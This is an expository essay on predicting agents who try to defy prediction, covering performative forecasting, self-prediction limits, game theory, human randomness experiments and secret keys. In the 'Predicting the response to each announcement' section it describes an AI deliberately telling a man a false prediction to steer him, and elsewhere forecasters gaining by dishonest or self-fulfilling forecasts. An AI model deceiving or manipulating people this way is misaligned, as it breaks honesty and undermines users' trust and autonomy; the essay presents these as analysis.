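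Randomizing avoids this problem too. Farina and Perdomo prove that many common training methods produce a series of models such that, if the forecaster picks one at random each time, no single model would have predicted the resulting data better. This holds however people respond, even if their responses change abruptly as the forecast changes. Against a contrarian, though, the forecasts are very close to one half, so they still don't indicate what the contrarian will choose next.

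Testing a model on real people takes time, so a large social media company might manage only a few dozen trials a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, found a method that needs far fewer trials when the forecaster wants high accuracy. The number of trials grows roughly as *d* log(1/*e*), where *d* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *e* is the permitted error. In earlier methods, it grew as a power of 1/*e*. The new method greatly reduces the number of trials for a model with ten adjustable values, but not for one with billions. They also show that if *ρ* is at most 1, the forecaster can average the mixture into a single stable model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for retraining language models.

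A stable model is not always a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error of all, when each model is judged on the data it produces.

### Predicting the response to each announcement

A predictor doesn't have to announce what it privately expects. Like the box with two lights, a contrarian who follows a known rule is easy to predict for anyone who knows what input the contrarian will receive. The predictor therefore predicts how the contrarian would respond to each thing it might reveal, instead of making a single forecast.

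Suppose a man has been drinking and is deciding whether to drive home or take a taxi. He hates being predictable, and an AI has worked out how he would respond to each message it could send:

| What the AI tells him | What he does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | drives |
| "You will take a taxi" | drives |
| "You will drive" | takes a taxi |

The AI can be right about every row, even though either prediction it could announce would be false. To get him home safely, it tells him that he will drive, so that he won't. His determination to prove it wrong makes him easy to steer. Engineers can also steer some chaotic physical systems with small, well-timed pushes.

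The stronger agent in *Diagonalization* treats the weaker one this way. It has to gather information about the weaker agent, predict its behaviour, and search for something to show it that reliably produces the desired response. The post suggests a defence against each step. The weaker agent can remove the stronger one from its surroundings, so that the stronger one learns less. It can behave erratically, so that predicting it takes more work. It can also refuse to look at information that the stronger agent controls, which makes a useful message harder to find. A commenter adds that erratic behaviour backfires if the stronger agent can already predict it, and that sticking to a few fixed routines is then safer.

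Steering also fails in some cases where nobody defends against it:

- The predictor may not know the contrarian's full rule. Knowing that he will do something else is enough only when there are two options.
- The response may be the same whatever the predictor reveals. If the man will drive in all three rows, the AI can predict this perfectly but needs something stronger than a message, such as taking his keys.
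- He may toss a coin on hearing any message. Then every row of the table is "50 per cent", and no message is better than another.
- False announcements cost trust. After a few evenings he may notice that the AI tells him he will drive whenever it wants him in a taxi. A good predictor would include this suspicion in its table, but once he stops caring what the AI tells him, the messages have no effect.

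### When an accurate forecast decides the outcome

A forecaster can also steer people using only accurate forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Suppose every depositor will withdraw their money if a trusted forecaster announces that more than 30 per cent of them will, and otherwise nobody will. Forecasts of 0 per cent and 100 per cent would both come true, so the forecaster's choice between them decides whether the bank survives.

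*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a post about an imaginary forecasting AI called the Predict-O-Matic, describes how a machine could arrive at such forecasts without anyone intending it. Its users might ask the same question repeatedly. Each new answer accounts for how people will respond to the previous one, and the answers keep changing until one comes true. In the bank example, a machine that starts at 20 per cent ends at 0, and one that starts at 40 ends at 100.

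The machine could also do this in a single forecast if it believes that some predictor, perhaps itself, is always right. It would reject any story of the future in which that predictor makes a mistake, and keep revising the story until the prediction and the outcome agree. The post's author admitted in the comments that this would not necessarily happen, since revising one part of the story can make another part less plausible. If a person always does the opposite of what is predicted, no consistent story exists.

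The way a forecaster is scored can also encourage them to steer the outcome. Suppose that a student's chance of passing an exam rises with a teacher's announced confidence, as *f*(*p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p*. (The numbers fit a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues.) The honest forecast is 75 per cent, because *f*(0.75) = 0.75, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. If the teacher announces 83.3 per cent, the true chance is only 76.7 per cent, yet the expected score improves to 0.1833 because the result is easier to predict. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster gains both from describing the outcome accurately and from making it more predictable, so the best score may go to a dishonest forecast.

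In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson examine training methods that give an AI no credit for its influence on the outcome. These methods lead to honest forecasts in cases like the student's, but they don't determine which forecast an AI should give when several would come true, as in the bank run.

The Predict-O-Matic post proposes that users instead ask what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast, and then what will happen if they take some particular action. The depositors' bank could ask what would happen if it heard no forecast, or if it borrowed more cash, and then choose. But if people always act on forecasts, nobody can check one that assumes they won't. To check, users would have to leave a few randomly chosen forecasts unread until they could compare them with what happened. A protective AI would therefore sometimes have to do nothing about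 a harm it had correctly predicted.

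## Predictors that must predict themselves or one another

Suppose an AI must predict on Monday whether a man will start a fight outside a bar on Saturday. If he sees police there on Friday, he will stay home on Saturday, and the AI decides on Friday whether to send them. On Monday the AI can work out how he would respond in each case, but to predict what he will do, it must also predict its own decision.

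According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor must predict itself once people discover that it exists, because their behaviour then depends on its behaviour and the two form a single system. This seems too strong. The predictor can account for a man's learning that it exists, and his later behaviour depends on its later behaviour only if some of what it does reaches him. This does happen when a protective AI sends police, because he will notice them.

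The AI could make its decision on Monday and stick to it, but then it could not use anything it learned on Tuesday. If it waits until Friday to decide, it has to predict on Monday the result of a calculation it has not yet done. It could simulate Friday's calculation on Monday if it had Friday's data and the calculation were smaller than the largest one it can run on Monday. A predictor that always uses all its computing power cannot simulate itself in this way, because the simulation would need at least one more step than it has.

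### Popper's arguments and MacKay's

Rummens and Cuypers summarize and reject three arguments by Popper that a machine cannot predict its own future. In two of them, Popper argues that a machine cannot completely describe its own act of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself to predict itself accurately. For example, a machine with a million bits of memory may need all of them to record what its memory contains, which leaves no room for calculating. Rummens and Cuypers set these two arguments aside because they want a limit that would hold even for a machine with unlimited memory. Real machines do have limited memory, but an AI doesn't need to know every bit of its memory to know whether it will send the police.

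The other argument uses Gödel's result that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether it will later be able to determine if the information it then holds is consistent. He argued that the computer can't make this prediction because it can't settle the later question. Rummens and Cuypers reply that someone could build a better predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an easily predicted error message.

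Takács objects that their own argument always involves a predictor and a separate agent, and so leaves out self-prediction. The objection is fair, but self-prediction often succeeds. For example, an AI that has decided to send the police, and expects to learn nothing that would change its mind, can predict that it will send them.

In *Man as a Mechanism*, the brain researcher Donald MacKay (1960) imagines a "super-scientist" who can calculate from a man's brain what he is about to decide. If the scientist shows him a description of his brain and he believes it, his brain changes. Sometimes the scientist can allow for this. If reading the description makes the man breathe faster, for example, the scientist can look for a description of his breathing that becomes correct when he reads it. But the part of his brain that will take in the description is blank beforehand, and a description that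 correctly shows it as blank becomes false once he has taken it in.

MacKay concluded that the description is not "the truth", because anyone would be right to believe the truth. For the man himself, the decision is "logically indeterminate" until he makes it.

Rummens and Cuypers think MacKay's standard for truth is too strict. He requires a true prediction to stay true whether or not the person hears it and believes it. But what people do usually depends on what they have heard, so by this standard no statement about anyone's future actions would be true or false. Suppose someone writes down that a man will take a taxi and locks the note in a drawer. If the man takes a taxi, the prediction was true, even if he would have driven after reading it. MacKay accepts that a prediction may be valid for the scientist who keeps it secret.

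A predictor can't avoid knowing what it predicts about itself, but this matters only if it has a reason to defy the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears a prediction that he will help a neighbour mend a shed, sees no good reason not to, and helps.

### When a machine knows its own decision too soon

Self-prediction can also interfere with choosing. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, examine the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store a complete model of it, and it has to treat its own decision as one more fact about the world. If the AI is already certain that it will send the police, it will have trouble working out what would happen if it didn't:

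P(fight | no police) = P(fight and no police) / P(no police) = 0/0

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can make a stranger mistake. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what it would get in each case, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Now consider this sentence:

*S*: If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

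If the agent found a proof of *S*, it would take the $5. The first half of *S* would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" sentence counts as true when its condition is false. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

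Demski and Garrabrant list reasoning about actions that an agent can prove it won't take among the major open problems. A protective AI has to compare what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it didn't, so it would be safer for the AI to make that comparison before it predicts its own choice.

### Wolpert's inference devices

A more general limit comes from Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, which covers any device that predicts, observes or remembers. Let *U* be the set of all possible histories of the universe, and *u* one of them. An "inference device" consists of two functions:

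- *X*(*u*) is the device's setup in history *u*, including its program, its data and the question it has to answer.
- *Y*(*u*) is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ(*u*) be some fact about the history, such as which side of a coin a person shows. The device infers Γ if, for each question of the form "Does Γ have this value?", there is a setup for which the device answers correctly in every history where that setup occurs.

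No device can infer everything. The proof takes Γ to be the opposite of the device's own answer:

Γ(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*)

Asking the device whether Γ equals 1 amounts to asking it, "Is your answer no?" If it answers yes, the correct answer is no, and vice versa. This is true in every history, so no setup lets the device answer correctly.

The question can also be about the future of a deterministic world. Under the laws of nature, the states of the universe at noon in which the device's display shows "yes" lead to a set of states at one o'clock. If the device is asked whether the universe will be outside that set at one o'clock, the answer it displays at noon will be wrong, even if its programmers have loaded the correct answer into it.

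The theorem assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics or the device, only that the device's answer is part of the universe and could be either yes or no. It holds even if there is no chaos or quantum randomness, and even if the device is a computer more powerful than any Turing machine.

Wolpert's theorem guarantees only that the device gets at least one question wrong, and that question may not interest anyone. He also proves that for any single fact there is some possible device that infers it, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular person's behaviour is unpredictable. (This result is also weak, because the device in the proof can have setups that each fit only one history of the universe.) The theorem matters in practice when a contrarian sees the device's answer and does the opposite, because a question about the contrarian is then a question about the device's own answer.

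*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) makes the related claim that no program can work out, for every possible environment, how far ahead its own predictions stay accurate, but it only sketches a proof. Even if the claim is true, a predictor can still estimate how reliable it is in one environment by comparing its past predictions with what happened.

### Two devices that try to infer each other

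Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices also requires that the setup of one device never restrict the setup of the other. Each combination of setups must occur in at least one possible history. Two such devices cannot infer each other.

Suppose they could. The first device then has a setup that correctly answers "Does the second device say yes?", and the second has a setup that correctly answers "Does the first device say no?" By assumption, both setups occur together in some history. In that history,

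*Y*₁ = *Y*₂ and *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁, so *Y*₁ = −*Y*₁

which is impossible. These are the equations of matching pennies, with one device trying to match and the other trying to differ. The result agrees with Lewis and Richardson's rejection of the compatibility premise, but Wolpert's proof doesn't mention time or computing power.

This theorem does not guarantee much failure either. One device may infer the other perfectly. The second then has no setup that guarantees a correct answer about the first, but the theorem sets no minimum for how often it is wrong. In the simplest probabilistic case, each device has two setups, and fair coins choose them independently. Wolpert gives a device an accuracy score of 1 if it can always be right and 0 if it does no better than chance, and proves that the product of the two scores is at most 1/4. His formulas also imply that the scores add up to at most 1. Both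 devices can therefore be right 75 per cent of the time, but if one is always right, the other is right only half the time.

Three devices can each infer the next in a circle, provided that the setups of any two restrict the setup of the third. If someone can set up all three independently, the circle is impossible.

Wolpert jokingly calls some of these results a "monotheism theorem", since at most one freely set device can infer all the others. Scriven made a similar point in 1965, when he wrote that omniscience is compatible only with belief in a single god. Neither result shows which of two rivals must fail. When one of them is a person trying to escape prediction, the outcome depends on what help that person has.

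### A person with a powerful helper

Scriven suggested that an agent could hire psychologists as good at observing as the predictor's. A person could now consult an AI helper instead. Suppose the predictor performs 10²¹ operations a second and the person has ten minutes to choose a side of the coin, so the predictor can perform 6 × 10²³ operations in that time. The person does whatever the helper advises, so predicting the person means predicting the helper. Suppose also that simulating one operation takes one operation, and that neither side has a shortcut.

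**If the helper has 1 per cent of the predictor's computing power**, the predictor wins. It can simulate all ten minutes of the helper's work in six seconds, while the helper would need almost 17 hours to repeat ten minutes of the predictor's work.

**The helper has 100 per cent of the predictor's computing power.** The helper and the predictor would each need at least one more operation than they have to finish simulating the other and use the result. Both have to guess, so each wins half the time.

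**If the helper has 200 per cent of the predictor's computing power,** it can repeat the predictor's ten minutes of work in five and tell the person to do the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would need twenty minutes to simulate the helper. The diagonal argument therefore applies again, and the predictor is always wrong unless it chooses its prediction by a coin toss that the helper can't foresee.

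A less efficient simulation makes it harder for either side to win outright. If simulating one operation takes ten operations, the predictor and the helper would each need ten times the other's computing power to finish simulating the other.

| Helper's share of the predictor's computing power | One operation to simulate one | Ten operations to simulate one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | predictor wins | predictor wins |
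| 100% | both guess | both guess |
| 200% | person wins | both guess |
| 1,000% | person wins | person wins |

The helper needs information as well as computing power. One of Scriven's conditions is that the agent knows what information the predictor is using. The helper therefore needs the predictor's program, its data about the person, any random numbers it uses, and everything it will observe before it commits itself. If the predictor watches the person through a camera until the last second, the helper has to know what the camera will show. Rummens and Cuypers point out that an agent can get such information only if the agent and the predictor have had some contact, directly or through intermediaries. A predictor that keeps its data secret may therefore be safe even from a much faster helper.

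The predictor needs the same kind of information about the helper. If a helper with 1 per cent of the predictor's computing power runs on a private computer that the predictor can't inspect, the predictor may be unable to work out what the helper will advise. The helper can't work out the prediction either, so both have to guess.

Scriven mentions an easier method for a person facing a predictor whose skill nobody can explain. The person can find a "matching predictor" that makes the same predictions. For example, if a company forecasts its customers' choices with a model that anyone can download, a customer with the same data can run the model and do the opposite of what it predicts. This works only if the company hasn't allowed for the customer consulting the model. If it has, its forecast depends on what the customer's copy will predict, and each side again has to simulate the other.

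### Rock, paper, scissors

The same regress arises in rock, paper, scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Suppose two AIs, Ada and Ben, can model each other, and Ada usually plays rock.

| What the player expects | Best reply |
|---|---|
| Ben expects Ada to play rock | paper |
| Ada expects Ben to play paper | scissors |
| Ben expects Ada to play scissors | rock |
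| Ada expects Ben to play rock | paper |

After three steps the replies repeat, so thinking further ahead doesn't lead to a better move. A player gains only by thinking exactly one step further than the opponent. If Ben knew where Ada would stop, he could go one step further and win, but she could do the same to him.

No pair of definite moves can end the regress. If the moves differ, the loser would rather have played something else, and if they are the same, both players would. The regress can end only if the players choose at random. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities that Ada plays rock, paper and scissors. If a win is worth one point and a loss costs one, Ben's average scores are:

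rock: *s* − *p*

paper: *r* − *s*

scissors: *p* − *r*

Ben's expected gains from playing rock, paper and scissors add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and Ben can profit by playing that move. Ada can prevent this only by playing each move a third of the time, and Ben has to do the same. If Ada played rock 40 per cent of the time and the other moves 30 per cent each, Ben could gain a tenth of a point per round by always playing paper. When both play each move equally often, each can model the other perfectly and still gain nothing, because the model gives only the probability of each move.

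Scriven describes a similar process for options that are not equally attractive. The agent might start by picking the best option until the predictor bets on it, and then switch, but the predictor can foresee the switch. He expects the agent to end up choosing at random, with a slight bias towards the better options, as in bluffing at poker.

Game theory gives a different answer if the predictor's only goal is to be right. In the example where staying in a job is worth 10 to the person, leaving is worth 4 and a surprise is worth 7, the two players are in equilibrium when the person stays half the time and the predictor predicts "stay" 13 times out of 14. If the person stayed any more often, the predictor would always predict "stay". Because the predictor usually predicts "stay", leaving is more likely to be a surprise, which exactly makes up for its lower value.

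### Whether such help is realistic

For a person to have a helper as strong as the predictor, someone has to make a comparable AI available and supply the computers to run it. These are separate problems. Suppose the computing power behind the strongest AI quadruples every year, and that a helper has whatever the strongest AI had some time ago:

| How far the helper trails | Share of the predictor's computing power |
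|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 25% |
| 2 years | 6% |
| 3 years and 4 months | 1% |

On these assumptions, if the delay were a few months, the two sides would be too close for either to simulate the other if simulation was at all inefficient. The helper would have to be more than three years behind to fall to 1 per cent.

But downloading a model doesn't give someone a data centre to run it on. On a home computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, even a model as skilled as the predictor would have only a millionth of the predictor's computing power. Renting time on a large system helps only in proportion to the person's share of it. If a company divided a system as powerful as the predictor equally among a million customers, each would again get a millionth. A government or a large company could plausibly have a helper of comparable power, but a private person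 probably couldn't, unless the owner of such a system agreed to help them.

An openly available model also has a disadvantage as a helper, because the predictor's owner can download it too. The predictor then has the helper's program and lacks only the person's private conversation with it and any random numbers the helper uses. However, even a small model can suggest tossing a coin, which takes no computing power.

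## Choosing at random, with coins or with a secret key

A person who chooses by flipping a coin needs no helper and doesn't need to know what the predictor expects. The predictor may know everything about the person and still be right only half the time, because it has to make its prediction before the coin lands.

### Why no predictor beats a fair coin

In matching pennies, let *p* be the probability that the agent shows heads and *q* the probability that the predictor does. If the two choices are independent, the predictor's accuracy is the chance that both show heads or both show tails:

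accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If *p* is one half, this becomes *q*/2 + (1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2, whatever *q* is. A longer calculation can only change *q*, so it does not help the predictor.

Any *p* other than one half is worse for the agent, because a predictor that knows *p* can always show the likelier side. Its accuracy is then the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is smallest when *p* is one half. The predictor can also guarantee itself 50 per cent accuracy by tossing its own coin, so neither player can force a better result. Game theorists call this result the minimax value of the game, which is zero pennies per round.

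With *n* equally good options, the agent picks each with probability 1/*n*. If the predictor names option *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, then

accuracy = *q*₁/*n* + *q*₂/*n* + … + *q*ₙ/*n* = 1/*n*

because the *q*s add up to 1. Someone who picks one of 20 trains at random holds every predictor to 5 per cent.

A biased coin can still give a fair choice. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested tossing it twice, counting heads-then-tails as "heads" and tails-then-heads as "tails", and starting again after two heads or two tails. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent.

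But the person has to follow the result of the toss. Suppose a man tosses a coin to decide whether to leave his job, and if it comes up "leave", he tosses again and follows the second result. He stays with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so a predictor that knows his habits can be right three times out of four by predicting that he will stay.

Obeying the coin can also mean giving up a better option. In the earlier example, staying in the job was worth 10, leaving was worth 4 and a surprise was worth 7. When both players randomize in the best way, each option is worth 10.5 to the man on average. If he stayed, as everyone expected, he would get 10, so randomizing gains him only half a point.

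Lewis and Richardson did not see randomizing as a problem, because a vending machine controlled by a coin toss would be as hard to predict as a person who followed the same toss. If the predictor can predict the toss, it can also predict what the person will do.

### How badly people randomize in their heads

Most of the experiments suggest that people without a coin or dice find it harder to choose unpredictably than Scriven expected. He thought they could easily invent a mental procedure no more predictable than a roulette wheel.

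In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies against people and won about 53 per cent of nearly 10,000 rounds. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler one. It sorted play into eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched between heads and tails from one to the next. For each situation, it stored whether the player had then stayed or switched the last two times that situation arose. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise it made a random prediction.

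A player who knew this rule could beat Shannon's machine in three rounds out of four. Suppose the machine has recorded the player staying twice in some situation. It predicts that the player will stay again, so the player switches and wins. The machine's record now holds one stay and one switch, so it guesses at random, and the player switches again. After two switches in a row, the machine predicts another switch, so the player stays and wins. The player always wins every second round and wins half of the others on average. This strategy is a form of diagonalization, and a person can carry it out because the machine is simple enough to simulate.

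About fifty years later, Scott Aaronson wrote a program that asks people to keep pressing either of two keys as randomly as they can. The program predicts each press by looking up which key the person has usually pressed after the same sequence of five. It predicted about 70 per cent of presses correctly. One student, who said he had just used his free will, held it to 50 per cent.

In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020), Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues found that 70 per cent overstates how predictable people are on average. They asked 34 volunteers to type 1,000 bits each, "as random as possible", and also recorded more than a hundred games in which people tried to outwit a predicting program. Their models used a stretch of someone's bits, typically 100 to 150, to guess the next five. The guesses were right about 64 per cent of the time, which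 in matching pennies would win a net 28 pennies every hundred rounds. People were about as predictable when they could see their gains and losses during the game. For a handful of volunteers, no model did better than chance.

It is hard to know how such people do it. *Predicting and generating time series by neural networks* describes an earlier exercise in which students had to write 1,000 bits by hand. A perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, predicted the bits better than chance. Some students kept its accuracy to 50 per cent, and later admitted that they had used random number generators or the digits of pi.

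People's choices are much harder to predict from short sequences. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) used two psychological theories to predict the last of eight imaginary coin flips from the first seven. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the theories improved on this by at most 0.0012. A forecaster would get the same improvement by guessing right about 53.5 per cent of the time and giving each guess that probability.

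People also randomize better when an opponent is trying to exploit them. Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), in *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, had 153 students choose rock, paper or scissors 600 times, with half a second for each choice. In the first and last 200 trials, the students just tried to be random. In the middle 200, most of them played against a computer that looked for patterns in their choices.

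Wong and colleagues measured randomness by how far a compression program could shorten each sequence, since repeated patterns make a sequence easier to compress. During the game, the students' sequences were statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudorandom ones. Telling the students they had to be random to win did not make their sequences any more random, and the improvement disappeared after the game. Their most common fault was avoiding long runs of the same choice, which explained up to 29 per cent of the differences in randomness.

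In Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, nine people played 108 matches of 300 moves against each other. Only a few sequences were more complex than any that people had produced against a random opponent. After one player countered the other's favourite recent move, the other's moves tended to become more varied. The study didn't manipulate anyone's play, so it can't prove that the countering caused this. If it did, a predictor that exploits a person's habits too openly may lead the person to abandon them.

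*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* found nearly random play even when the opponent didn't try to exploit the players. But this was true of the players as a group, and a group can look random when its members are not. If one person always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, the group plays each move a third of the time.

In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (2024), Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues suggest that people find randomizing difficult because the mind usually produces possibilities by moving from one to another nearby. They argue that this makes people too erratic in many tasks but too regular when they try to be random.

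None of these experiments shows how unpredictable people are to a predictor that knows more than their past choices. Simple models achieved the figure of 64 per cent with about a hundred bits of data. The compression test can't detect every pattern. The digits of pi would pass it, but anyone who recognizes them can predict the next one.

### Dice, coins and quantum devices

People have long used dice, cards and coins to make random choices, and Kim and colleagues suggest that they may have sensed the limits of their own ability to choose at random. But a tossed coin follows the laws of mechanics, so a predictor that measured its speed and spin precisely enough as it left the hand could calculate how it would land.

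Scriven knew that dice are predictable in principle, but thought this would not interest a working scientist. It matters more when the predictor is a superintelligent AI with cameras in the room. The person should then toss the coin only after the predictor has committed to a prediction, because the predictor would then have to predict how the person's hand will move.

A quantum device avoids even this risk, according to the standard understanding of quantum physics. It might send single particles of light at a half-silvered mirror, with a detector on either side. Each particle has an equal chance of reaching either detector, and nothing in its past determines which.

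But the buyer of such a device has to trust the manufacturer. The device might just read from a long list of stored random numbers, and the predictor might have a copy. No statistical test of the output could reveal this, because the numbers on the list would look perfectly random.

Physicists can rule out such a list by testing two boxes together. The boxes stand far enough apart that no signal can travel between them during a round. Each receives a question, 0 or 1, chosen by a coin toss, and answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers agree, except when both questions are 1, when the answers must differ.

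Suppose that a list fixed the answers in advance. Let *a*₀ and *a*₁ be the first box's answers to the two questions, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ the second box's. To win every time, they would need

*a*₀ = *b*₀, *a*₀ = *b*₁, *a*₁ = *b*₀ and *a*₁ ≠ *b*₁

The three equations make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last condition. A list can therefore win for at most three of the four pairs of questions, or 75 per cent of the time. Boxes that share suitable pairs of quantum particles can win about 85 per cent of the time. If they do, even whoever built the boxes can't predict any of the answers better than they could predict a fair coin toss.

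This is called certified randomness, and it would work even if the person bought the boxes from the predictor. The person would still need some random questions to start with, and would have to prevent the boxes from communicating with each other or sending their answers to the predictor before the person used those answers.

### Running out of coins

A person who wants to choose at random 1,000 times needs 1,000 fair coin tosses. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2018) showed that if a person has fewer than *n*(1 − *g*) tosses for *n* rounds, a predictor with unlimited computing power can win at least *g* pennies per round on average (Lemma 3.1).

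Suppose the agent tosses a coin twice and then uses a fixed rule to turn the two results into four plays:

| Tosses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | H | H | T | H |
| heads, tails | H | T | H | H |
| tails, heads | T | H | H | T |
| tails, tails | T | T | T | H |

The predictor knows the rule but not the tosses. It can only guess in the first two rounds, but those rounds show which row the agent is using, so it predicts the last two correctly. On average it gets three rounds out of four right.

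The general proof uses the same idea. The predictor lists every possible result of the agent's coin tosses and works out what the agent would play for each. In every round, it shows the side that the agent would show under most of the results still on the list. It then crosses out the results under which the agent would have played differently.

Let *m* be the share of entries in the majority. The predictor's expected winnings for the round are 2*m* − 1 pennies. It also learns something about the tosses, which we can measure in bits. Cutting the list in half is worth one bit, cutting it to a quarter is worth two, and so on. The average gain in information is

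−*m* log₂ *m* − (1 − *m*) log₂(1 − *m*)

| Share in the majority | Expected pennies | Expected bits learned | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is never less than 1, so over *n* rounds the predictor's pennies and bits add up to at least *n* on average. The predictor can't learn more bits than the agent started with, so on average its pennies must total at least *n* minus that number.

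With 600 random bits for 1,000 rounds, *g* is 0.4, and the predictor wins at least 400 pennies. To win 400 more rounds than it loses, it must be right in 700 and wrong in 300:

accuracy ≥ (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70 per cent

Budinich and Fortnow also show that the agent can limit the predictor to this figure. The agent tosses a coin in each of the first 600 rounds and follows a fixed pattern in the other 400. The predictor is right, on average, in half of the first 600 rounds and in all of the last 400, which again makes 700.

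However, the list for 600 bits has 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. No computer could write it down, and Budinich and Fortnow point out that finding the majority is extremely hard in general, even without a list. The lemma applies to a predictor with unlimited computing power. The result can be completely different for a predictor whose power is limited, even if it is vastly more powerful than a person.

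### How a short secret can replace a thousand coins

A person can toss a coin repeatedly to generate a short secret key, then use a computer to expand it into a long pseudorandom sequence of choices. Without the key, it is not feasible to work out the next choice from the earlier ones, though anyone who has the key can work out every choice in advance.

One method, which Budinich and Fortnow use in a proof, relies on a one-way function *f* that turns each number into a different number of the same length:

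1. Choose two secret numbers *x* and *y*, written in 0s and 1s, by tossing a coin for each digit.
2. Apply *f* to *x*, then apply it to the result, and so on, once for each round of the game.
3. For each of these results, count the places where both it and *y* have a 1. If the count is odd, write down heads. If it is even, write down tails.
4. Play what you have written down in reverse order, starting with the last.

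For example, if the result is 1011 and *y* is 0110, the third place is the only one where both have a 1, so the person writes down heads. The reverse order protects the person because each new play comes from an earlier stage of the calculation. To predict it from the previous plays, the predictor would in effect have to run *f* backwards.

Budinich and Fortnow's second theorem concerns players limited to polynomial time, meaning that their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. Two such players can hold each other extremely close to 50 per cent using a short secret of far fewer than *n* random bits if and only if one-way functions exist. The number of bits can grow as slowly as any positive power of *n*. If it grows as the square root, a million rounds would take 1,000 bits.

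In one direction, the proof uses an earlier theorem that one-way functions can be turned into pseudorandom generators. By definition, no fast test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses. A fast predictor that won noticeably often against that output would provide such a test, because a good score against an unknown sequence would show that the sequence wasn't really random.

If one-way functions don't exist, every method of stretching a short secret leaves some pattern that a fast program can use to guess the next play more than half the time. At least one player would then do better by using such a program.

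Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended these results from matching pennies to every two-player game in which one side wins what the other loses. They proved that if one-way functions don't exist, a fast predictor can gain a noticeable advantage over any opponent whose randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds, by gradually reconstructing the opponent's secret. The paper left open how large that advantage can be.

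They also found games in which a few random bits are enough for any number of rounds, even against a player with unlimited computing power. In these games, everyone can do better by cooperating than by guarding against the worst the others could do. The players can follow a predictable plan, and the threat of retaliation keeps them to it. Most dealings between a person and a protective AI would presumably be more like these games than like matching pennies, because people usually have no reason to hide what they will do.

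### The cost of trying every key

The simplest attack on a secret key is to try every possible key. For each one, the predictor computes the plays that key would have produced and compares them with what the person has done so far. After a few more rounds than the key has bits, usually only the right key fits.

A key of 128 bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At 10³⁰ keys a second:

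3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10³⁰ = 3.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 11 years

That speed is a billion times the rate at which the predictor in the earlier examples could test keys, even if each test took only one operation.

| Length of key | Time at 10²¹ keys a second | Time at 10³⁰ keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 nanoseconds |
| 80 bits | 20 minutes | about a microsecond |
| 128 bits | 11 billion years | 11 years |
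| 256 bits | 4 × 10⁴⁸ years | 4 × 10³⁹ years |

On average, the predictor finds the key halfway through the search. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about the square root of the number of tries. It could then find a 256-bit key in about as many steps as an ordinary computer needs for a 128-bit key. The person could make the search as long as it was before by tossing the coin another 256 times.

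The side with vastly more computing power wins when each has to simulate the other, but a secret key reverses the advantage. Each extra bit takes the person one coin toss and doubles the predictor's work, so 20 more tosses offset a millionfold increase in the predictor's speed. Whether the predictor can break a given key therefore depends on exactly how much computing power it has. A predictor that could try 10³⁰ keys a second would easily break an 80-bit key but could not break a 256-bit one.

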